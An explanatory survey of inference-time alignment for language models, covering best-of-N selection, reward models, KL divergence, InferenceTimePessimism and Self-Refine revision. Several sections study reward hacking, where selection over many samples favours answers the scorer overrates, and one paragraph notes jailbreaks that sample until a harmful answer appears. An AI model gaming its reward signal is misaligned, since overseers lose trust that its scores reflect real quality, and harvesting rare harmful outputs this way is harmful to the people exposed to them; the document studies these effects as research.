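# Inference-time alignment of language models and the use of rejected responses

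## Preference pairs, reward models and alignment at inference time

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent, but its answers can still be unhelpful, false or dangerous. In this research, alignment means bringing a model's answers closer to what people want. Developers do most of this in training, by adjusting the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is in use. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) places the intervention in decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, also count best-of-N, in which a system samples N finished answers, scores them and returns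 the one with the highest score. Inference-time alignment also includes revision, in which the model criticises and rewrites an answer it has already given.

Both procedures generate answers that they then reject. With N at sixteen, a best-of-N system generates and scores sixteen answers and shows the user one. Each of the other fifteen took about as much computation to produce, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) lists delay and memory use among the drawbacks of raising N. The system discards those fifteen answers along with their scores. Several families of methods try to use the discarded scores, and researchers disagree about how much this helps.

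### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

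$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The policy before alignment is the reference model.

The software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different answers from run to run. Early tokens also constrain later ones. An answer that opens by praising one university will probably keep discussing it, while one that opens with a numbered list will probably name several.

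*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this. The question, from a benchmark of 805 user instructions, AlpacaEval 2, is which universities are among the best for studying robotics. The model sampled four answers, and a second model scored them −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The lowest-scoring answer names one university, and the highest-scoring answer lists five.

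### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Scores like these come from a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between responses. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). In Xiao and Zhu's example, a customer asks about a late parcel. One reply apologises and promises to sort it out, and the other tells the customer that stuff happens. Developers could collect ratings on a five-point scale instead, but raters use such scales differently, and a model fitted to the absolute numbers would reproduce that inconsistency.

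According to *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), whoever builds a preference dataset chooses the prompts and the two sources of responses, which are often the same model. Only the preferences come from outside, from whoever judges the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these judgments as ground truth, because two reasonable people may disagree and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is false.

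To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model. They feed it the prompt and the response as one sequence, take the vector of numbers that the network computes at the last token, and map that vector to a single score $r(x, y)$. Training then rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It sets the probability that the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ at

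$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model scores both responses equally, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, its probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Differentiating the loss shows that a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, and that the push is strongest for pairs the reward model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends on the gap between the two scores, so it cannot be computed without a rejected response.

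The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so the minus sign in −0.3 doesn't make that answer a bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 6.2 between the best and worst robotics answers means that the best should win about 99.8% of comparisons. The −3.5 answer should beat the −5.2 answer about 85% of the time. These percentages are only as good as the reward model and the formula, and the formula is fairly rigid. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C about 78% of the time. Real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate.

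The reward model learns from pairs but scores one response at a time. This makes it convenient at inference, since ranking sixteen new answers takes sixteen scores and no further human labels.

### KL divergence and win rate

Two measures recur whenever researchers compare alignment methods. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence in full) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

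$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we sample answers from the new policy, find how many times likelier each one is under that policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the reference model gives a one-university answer and a five-university answer equally often, and the new policy gives the five-university answer nine times in ten. The divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

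KL divergence matters because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy to score highly on the reward model, and they normally subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence so that the policy doesn't drift far from the reference model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward signal is at best a proxy, and that training goes wrong when it optimizes a proxy too hard. When the reward-model score rises but actual quality stays the same or declines, this is called reward hacking. It can also occur at inference time. A best-of-N system changes no weights, but its users receive answers from a different distribution than the reference model's, and the KL divergence between the two can also be measured.

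Win rate is how often a method's response beats a baseline's response to the same prompt. Zhang and Ranganath write it as the probability that a judge prefers the method's response, averaged over prompts and over the responses of both the method and the baseline. They also prove that any evaluation that respects both the judge's preferences and how often the method produces each response must be a win rate, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. In practice the judge is often another language model. *LRHP* (2024) describes a typical procedure, in which GPT-4 labels each pair as a win for either side or a tie, then labels it again with the responses in the opposite order, because position can affect the verdict. Judges may also favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 publishes a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one.

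A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the judge. But when a method chooses its answers by their reward-model score, a win rate is usually better evidence than the average of that score, because the method will raise the score whether or not people would like the answers more.

### Three things called a rejected response

In a preference dataset, a rejected response is the one that a person, or a model acting as judge, ranked below the other response in a pair. Its prompt is probably different from the current user's, and a different model may have written the response. The label is relative, so a good answer is rejected if the other one was better.

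During inference, a rejected response is an answer that the policy has just sampled for the current prompt and that scored below at least one other sample. In best-of-N, this includes every sample except the winner, but Li and colleagues use the term only for the lowest scorer. Such an answer gives direct evidence of how this model falls short on this prompt, which a stored pair for another prompt can't. However, the scores are subject to the reward model's errors, and the rejected answer may be only slightly worse than the chosen one. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, about AI tools for 2D animation, the chosen answer lists seven programs and the rejected one lists five.

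Mathematics and programming allow a third meaning, an answer that a checker has marked wrong. The checker compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the code against tests. Each answer is judged independently of the other samples, so all sixteen may fail, or none. The result can change with what the checker examines. Xiao and Zhu show two solutions to a puzzle about how many apps a girl has on her phone. Both reach the correct answer, 35, but the second does so through faulty steps. A checker that checks only final answers accepts both, while one that grades each step would mark errors in the second.

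Researchers often turn one of these objects into another. Li and colleagues, for instance, built a training set by sampling five responses to each prompt and labelling the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. This conversion can lose information. If all five responses to a mathematics problem are wrong, one of them is still labelled "chosen", and nothing in the pair shows that it is wrong.

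### Four places where a rejected response can act

A best-of-N system discards the low-scoring samples for each prompt, but its reward model learned to score from a dataset of rejected responses. A fair comparison between methods has to distinguish this use of rejected responses, which people tend to overlook, from the discarding of samples at inference time.

A rejected response can also go into the prompt, where the model reads it before writing a new one. Li and colleagues give the model the user's question, the rejected response and the chosen response, and ask it to explain why one was chosen over the other. For comparison, they also run a version that shows the model only the best response so far. The prompt is the easiest of the four places to reach because it requires no access to the model's internals, but its space is limited. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language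 Models* (2025) mentions the 4,096-token window of LLaMA-2-13B. Newer models accept far more, but every rejected response in the prompt still adds to the computation needed to generate the next one.

Other methods adjust token probabilities during generation. Contrastive decoding compares each candidate token's probability under a preferred and a dispreferred distribution, and favours tokens that are more likely under the preferred one. The two distributions can come from two models. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which uses the contrast between an aligned model and its reference model to guide the decoding of a third, unaligned model. Any rejected responses used to train the aligned model then affect the output indirectly. Related methods change activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token, by shifting them away from a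 pattern typical of dispreferred text.

Finally, rejected responses can change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses and usually does not use rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the rejected response in each pair directly affects the policy. Lambert describes the difference as teaching a model a specific response versus teaching it which of two responses is better, with negative feedback about what to avoid. Changes to the weights affect the model's responses to all later prompts, without anyone having to store or show the rejected text again.

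Given the four robotics answers, selection returns the −0.3 answer and drops the other three. Revision puts the −0.3 answer back into the prompt, with or without the −6.5 answer, and has the model criticise and rewrite it. Steering generates a new answer, and at each token it lowers the probability of continuations typical of text like the −6.5 answer. Training stores the −0.3 and −6.5 answers as a preference pair and adjusts the weights to make the first more probable relative to the second.

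Most of these accounts use only the best and worst answers and omit those at −5.2 and −3.5, which discards some of the ranking. Four ranked answers contain six ordered pairs, and Xiao and Zhu give a listwise version of the reward-model loss that averages over all six.

### Where the positions part

Advocates of selection argue that the scorer has already learned from past rejected responses, so a system with spare computation should draw more samples and keep the best. Advocates of revision reply that the best sample may still have faults the model can fix after a critique identifies them, though they disagree about whether the critique needs a rejected response for contrast. Others favor steering, which corrects the text during generation, because selection can only return an answer the model has sampled. The argument for training is that corrections at inference must be repeated for every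 prompt, whereas a change to the weights carries over to later prompts.

Much of this disagreement is about whether rejected responses carry information that chosen ones lack. A reward model may have learned that information when the policy has not, in which case the question is whether a score for each answer conveys enough of it. Where a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, a narrower dispute is whether penalising wrong answers during training improves a model more than imitating right ones. The remaining question is whether putting a wrong answer in the prompt helps the model avoid the mistake or makes the mistake more likely. It might become more likely because a language model's next token depends on all the preceding text, including text labelled as bad.

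## The case for keeping the best of many samples and dropping the rest

Best-of-N has a single setting, N, the number of responses it draws independently from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in work on summarization. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which best-of-N matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Meta used best-of-N outputs as training examples for Llama 2.

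### What N samples buy

Suppose for now that the scorer is exact, meaning it ranks answers as the final judge would, and that no two answers tie. The best-of-N system draws N answers and the reference model draws one. All N+1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The reference model wins only if its answer is the best, which has probability 1/(N+1). The win rate of best-of-N is therefore N/(N+1).

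The KL divergence takes one more step. Replace every answer by its percentile $u$, the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. Under the reference model $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below some percentile $u$ only if all N samples do, which has probability $u^N$, so best-of-N makes an answer at percentile $u$ exactly $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. With N = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely and a median answer half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns gives

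$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises the win rate by 14 points. Going from 16 to 64 adds about four more, and going from 64 to 256 adds one.

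Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound, and that N/(N+1) is also only an upper bound on the win rate. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-4 returns the bad one only when all four samples are bad, which happens one time in sixteen. The true KL divergence is then 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. The win rate is 72% rather than 80%, because best-of-4 and the original model often both return the good output and tie. However large N gets, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats and the win rate never exceeds 75%.

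The formulas are inaccurate when the same answer appears repeatedly among the samples. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found the KL formula loose even at N of about 20. For an open-ended request, where any particular wording is very improbable, the formula is close to exact. Correcting it makes best-of-N look better, because published curves that used the formula overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the reference model.

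### Why it is hard to beat at the same KL divergence

Best-of-N wins almost as often as any policy can at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is again the percentile and $c$ sets how far the policy moves from the reference. Best-of-N multiplies it by $N u^{N-1}$. Both factors are small for poor answers and rise steeply near the top. The gap in win rate is widest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%. At N = 4, where the divergence is 0.64 nats, the win rates are 80.0% and roughly 80.4%.

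The optimum is taken over all policies, however they were produced, so a model that has been retrained, steered or asked to revise its work can't do noticeably better on this measure without moving further from the reference model.

Gui and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning has to estimate its KL divergence from a limited number of samples and then optimizes against that estimate, so it can exploit its errors. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it never estimates the KL divergence. In their experiments, the measured KL divergence was also a poor guide to changes a reader would notice, such as much longer answers.

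The result assumes an exact scorer. The comparison is also at equal KL divergence, not equal computation, and best-of-64 takes about 64 times as much computation as a single answer. The win rate is against the model's own reference policy, so even if every answer the reference model can give to some prompt is wrong, best-of-64 still wins 98.5% of comparisons as long as the judge can rank the wrong answers.

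### The argument that the losers have done their work

One argument for discarding the other samples is that the reward model has already learned what makes an answer lose from the rejected responses in its training data, and it uses this to score each new sample. When it gives one of the robotics answers −6.5 and another −0.3, the low score already provides the negative evidence.

A defender of selection can argue that the text of the −6.5 answer adds nothing beyond its score, whether the system shows that text to the policy or steers away from it. If the reward model can detect what is wrong with the text, the score already reflects the fault, and the system chose the winner partly for lacking it. If the reward model can't detect the fault, the system had no grounds for treating the text as an example of it. On this view, rejected responses matter a great deal, but only when developers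 build the scorer. Once a losing sample has a score, computation is better used to draw another sample than to reuse that one.

This is a good argument, and easy to underrate because best-of-N looks so wasteful, but it is weak in the step from the scorer to the policy. A reward model may give a bad answer a low score, but that single number doesn't identify what was wrong with the answer. Best-of-N doesn't need that information because it only picks among finished answers, but a policy that writes new answers does. Gui and colleagues themselves list best-of-N's use of only the winning sample as a limitation, and they train a model on the best and worst samples of each batch.

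### When preferences are enough to learn a selector

The argument also assumes that developers can learn a good scorer from labelled responses. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) ask when that is possible in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. Earlier theory started with a reward model of some given accuracy, but their learner starts with only data.

In this setting, every response is either acceptable or unacceptable. Each training example consists of a prompt, $k$ responses sampled from the reference model, and a label for each response. On every prompt, the reference model gives an acceptable response with probability at least $\gamma > 0$. The rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses is unknown but belongs to a known class of rules. A class is learnable if a finite amount of data and a finite number of samples per prompt let the learner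 pick an acceptable response as reliably as desired.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the length of the longest list the class can shatter, where each item in the list is a prompt with two responses. The class shatters a list of $d$ items if, for each of the $2^d$ ways of labeling one response in each pair as good, some rule in the class accepts the good responses and rejects the others. Intuitively, if the class can shatter arbitrarily long lists, knowing which responses were good in earlier pairs doesn't help predict which is good in the next.

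The proof that a finite dimension suffices is constructive, and it shows where rejected responses enter:

1. From each training example, pick two of the $k$ responses at random. Discard the pair if both are acceptable or both are not.
2. From the remaining pairs, each with one acceptable and one rejected response, learn a comparator that predicts which of two responses is the good one.
3. For a new prompt, sample $k$ responses, compare every pair, and return the response with the most wins.

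If the comparator gets every mixed pair right, the last step can't fail. With B bad responses in the batch, each good response beats all B, while a bad one can beat at most the other B − 1. If the reference model succeeds one time in five and a failure rate of one in twenty is acceptable for the selector, 19 samples are enough, given sufficient training data.

This learner gets all its information from contrasts between good and rejected responses, and afterwards it uses losing samples only as opponents. This is fairly direct support for discarding rejected responses, but it doesn't prove that they are indispensable. Hanneke and colleagues discuss work by Joshi and colleagues (2026), who learn from correct demonstrations alone when the class of candidate rules is finite.

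Hanneke and colleagues also show that training a binary scorer and then running ordinary best-of-N can fail on a problem that a comparator solves. Suppose the possible answers to each prompt come in a fixed order, and all answers up to some cut-off are acceptable, but the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. If the samples are the last acceptable answer and the first unacceptable one, a scorer that learned in advance to output only "accept" or "reject" can do no better than guess, while a comparator that has learned to prefer the earlier answer is always right. The paper leaves open whether a scorer with real-valued outputs would also fail. Commonly used reward models have such outputs and learn from comparisons, so the example is less of a concern for them. The theory also doesn't yet cover true preference data, in which a label only means that one response is better than the other.

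### Selection cannot return what the model never samples

The theory just described assumes that the reference model always has some chance of success. Best-of-N depends completely on this assumption about coverage, the probability the reference model gives to good responses. If a good response has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of N samples is good is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is zero for every N when $p$ is zero. When $p$ is one in a thousand, 64 samples contain a good answer about 6% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000 samples.

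Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound that applies to every method that only samples from the reference model and scores what it gets. They compare the method with a target policy $\pi^*$ that earns high true reward, and they measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

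This is the average factor by which the target policy outweighs the reference model on the target's own answers. If the target gives only correct answers, in the reference model's own proportions, and the reference model is right one time in a hundred, $C$ is 100. A high number means poor coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on answers from the reference model. Then for any method of this kind there are cases where its expected true reward falls short of the target's by at least

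$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Poor coverage multiplies the shortfall caused by an imperfect scorer. With $C$ at 100 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. More computation doesn't help, because the bound doesn't contain $N$.

Changing the sampled text can remove this limit, but improving the selection rule can't. Methods that intervene in decoding, such as gradient-guided reward optimization, change the text while the model is writing it, and revision changes it afterwards. Sampling many answers can also help attackers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, an attacker who samples enough answers and scores them for harm will find it, and Beirami and colleagues mention published jailbreaks that work this way.

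### More samples, worse answers

A larger N can do harm when the reward model is imperfect. Suppose that one sampled answer in a thousand is bad but has some quirk that makes the reward model give it the top score. Best-of-64 returns such an answer about 6% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always. Drawing more samples makes a rare overrated answer more likely to turn up, just as it does a rare good one, so reward hacking can happen through selection alone, without any training.

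Huang and colleagues prove a bound on best-of-N in which both effects appear. Up to constant factors, and provided N is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall in expected true reward is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good answer likelier to turn up. The second grows with N because best-of-N can make any given answer up to N times as likely as it was, errors included. The best N balances the two, and even then the shortfall in the worst cases is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the limit for any method is of order $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001 that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, leaving coverage and constants aside. The trouble is that N has two jobs. It has to be large to find good answers and small to avoid trusting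 the scorer too far.

With a well-chosen N, best-of-N does reach the limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no answer is vastly more likely under the target policy than under the reference model. This condition is stricter than one on the average coverage $C$. This exception matters for the experiments below.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' remedy gives the second job to a separate setting, $\beta$. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

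1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them all.
2. Find a threshold $\lambda$ such that the average of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ over the N scores $\hat r$ equals 1.
3. Go through the responses one at a time. Accept each with probability $(\hat r - \lambda)/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$, or zero if its score is below the threshold, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the algorithm accepts none, return one further sample from the reference model.

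(The theory uses fresh samples in the third step. The experiments reused the first batch and, when nothing was accepted, fell back on best-of-N.)

A larger $\beta$ means less trust in the scorer. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the threshold is one third. The algorithm then accepts the top response with probability 0.85, the second with 0.25 and the third with 0.10, and it never accepts the last. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.7 and only the top response can pass, much as in best-of-N. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the threshold drops to zero and even the 0.2 response can pass.

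The algorithm limits the damage from overrated responses by capping how much likelier it can make any response than the reference model does. The cap is a factor of about $(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, however large N gets. With the threshold at one third and $\beta$ at 0.2, that factor is 3.3, so the overrated one-in-a-thousand answer appears about 0.3% of the time at most, where best-of-8,192 would return it almost always. The algorithm approximates the policy that maximizes the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Like KL divergence, chi-squared divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but it penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$ the algorithm reaches the $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ limit up to a constant. They also prove that for any fixed $\beta$ its performance stays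 above a guaranteed floor as N grows, though it can still decline toward that floor. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows in practice, so it has to be tuned.

Soft best-of-N is a similar but simpler idea. It picks one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. With the four robotics scores, it returns the −0.3 answer 95% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 46% of the time at a temperature of 5. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the KL-penalized policy from reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues note that no choice of penalty guarantees the optimal limit for that policy. Reproducing the policy exactly by rejection sampling also takes many samples, because the number needed grows as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples, compared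 with on the order of ten for the chi-squared version.

All of these corrections use the rejected samples' scores to determine how far to trust the selected sample, although the algorithm still discards the rejected text. The threshold $\lambda$ is a function of all N scores, and a high score counts for less when many others are close to it.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with a single correct answer: GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MATH (harder competition problems). They sampled 20,000 responses per prompt and simulated different values of N by drawing from that pool. They paired small reference models from 2023 and 2024 with four reward models, ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (7 billion).

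As the theory predicts, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K with OASST as the scorer rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward-model score kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
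| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism is ahead in eight of the twelve cells, but the margins of error are about one point on GSM8K, four on MATH and five or six on MMLU. Only the gap on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer, clearly exceeds them. In that cell, drawing 8,192 samples and keeping the highest-scoring one gave lower accuracy than answering once. With the two larger reward models, best-of-8,192 did well on every benchmark, so the harm from reward hacking depends heavily on the scorer.

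The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, which ran with the best $\beta$ for each case, while best-of-N ran at a fixed 8,192 samples rather than at its own best N. This is a fair test of what happens when someone draws many samples without tuning N, but it isn't evidence that the new algorithm beats a well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gaps to tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. On such tasks, the target policy meets the stricter coverage condition, and their theory then predicts that best-of-N will be close to optimal. They expect larger differences on tasks with finer grading, such as judging a whole proof, but left those for later work.

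### Expected reward or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) push back against Huang and colleagues' paper, which Block also worked on. They point out that in that paper's experiments, an optimally tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. They think the earlier theory measured the wrong thing.

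Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true reward and the scorer's quality by its squared error. But outside mathematics and programming, nobody observes a true reward. People and judge models only pick the better of two answers. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate and the scorer's quality by its pairwise error, which is roughly how often it misorders two answers sampled from the reference model. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or best-of-N's choices.

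In this setting, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound on the lost win rate again has two parts. One grows with N times the pairwise error. The other shrinks as N grows and measures how much probability the target policy assigns to answers that the reference model almost never gives. A matching lower bound shows that no method that only samples answers and scores them can do substantially better in general.

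Best-of-N can be suboptimal in one paper and optimal in the other because the papers use different measures, reward and win rate. Suppose a model's answers have rewards between 0.1 and 0.2, except for one in a hundred, which has a reward of 1. A method that always returns the best ordinary answer wins 99% of comparisons with the reference model. One that always returns the rare answer wins 99.5%, counting ties as half, but its reward is five times as high. Huang and colleagues' worst cases for best-of-N depend on rare answers with large effects on reward, and according to Sriraman and Block such answers barely affect win rate. On all of the benchmarks above, every answer is either right or wrong, so the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both theories favour a tuned best-of-N.

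The disagreement is therefore about what to measure. For everyday chat, the win rate seems the better choice, since preference data supply little else. But a win rate ignores severity. A slightly clumsy answer and one that gets someone hurt may both lose to the same alternative, and each counts as one loss. Where a few terrible answers matter more than a general improvement, expected reward is closer to what people care about, provided someone can say how bad each outcome is. Sriraman and Block show that their own guarantee of a small pairwise error doesn't ensure a small loss of expected reward.

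They agree that a large N makes reward hacking more likely, but their fix is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N samples, ranks them, and returns one at random from the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$, where $M$ is a fixed number. If $M$ is 16, that means the top 4 of 64 samples, or the top 100 of 1,600. As N grows, this approaches a random draw from the best sixteenth of the reference model's outputs. No answer becomes more than about 16 times likelier than under the reference model, so the overrated one-in-a-thousand answer appears at most about 1.6% of the time. Extra samples then only improve the estimate of where the top sixteenth begins, and the guarantee never worsens as N grows. Their paper also constructs cases where the chi-squared method's loss in win rate is larger than this method's by an arbitrarily large factor.

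Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments, and $M$ needs tuning just as $N$ did. They expect plain best-of-$N$ to remain the usual choice wherever people don't need the guarantee against large $N$. Their main results concern win rates against the reference model itself. On a benchmark like AlpacaEval, where the opponent is a different and often stronger model, the bounds get worse in proportion to how much more likely the opponent's answers are under the opponent than under the reference model, and that ratio could be very large.

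### What it costs

Even when best-of-N is the right rule, it requires generating N answers. Beirami and colleagues analyse a variant called rewind-and-repeat, which can reduce this computation by sampling only until an answer's score passes a set threshold. If one answer in four passes, it takes four samples on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4. It also moves further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats against 0.64. Best-of-10 would win 90.9% at about the same KL divergence as rewind-and-repeat, so rewind-and-repeat makes better use of computation, while best-of-N is better for staying close to the reference model. Selecting block by block during generation, instead of choosing among whole answers at the end, reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the samples.

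Speculative rejection (Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation in another way. It starts many answers at once, scores them while they are unfinished, and abandons the weakest, for a reported 16- to 32-fold saving. The method relies on early scores predicting final ones, so it may discard an answer that begins badly but ends well. It uses low scores only to decide which answers to stop generating, and does not change how the reference model writes the others.

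## The case for revising answers, with and without a rejected one to compare

Poor coverage limits best-of-N, and revision gets around this limit by changing the prompt. Adding a first answer and a list of its faults to the question changes the model's distribution over answers, so a response that appears once in a thousand samples from the question alone may become quite likely. The new distribution could also be worse, depending mostly on the critique.

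### Self-Refine and the critique loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a loop in which one model does all the work:

1. The model answers the prompt.
2. A second prompt asks it for feedback on that answer. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that names a phrase to change and an action to take.
3. A third prompt contains the question, every earlier answer and all the feedback, and asks for a new answer.
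4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or until the feedback signals that nothing needs fixing. The system returns the last answer.

In one example, the first answer is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N with a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better, so the second program uses the formula. The method uses no reward model or competing samples. The model's earlier drafts stay in the prompt so that it can avoid repeating their mistakes.

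The pattern is slightly older than Self-Refine. In Constitutional AI (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a prompt, criticise the answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, so the revisions were used as training data rather than shown to users as replies.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points, but the gains varied widely. The largest was 49 points, for GPT-4 on dialogue, though this overstates the effect. It is the difference between the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the revised answers (74.6%) and the original ones (25.4%), so the revised answers' win rate was about 25 points above an even split. ChatGPT also improved at writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts, with its coverage of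 the concepts rising from 44% to 67%.

Revising its answers with its own feedback barely improved ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics, which went from 74.8% to 75.0%. The model's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, so it approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong.

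Other experiments in the paper also suggest that the critique is the weak part. In acronym generation, the model scored 56.4 with specific feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 48.0 with none. In reversing the sentiment of a review, its score fell from 43.2 to zero without feedback. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in programming and mathematics. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

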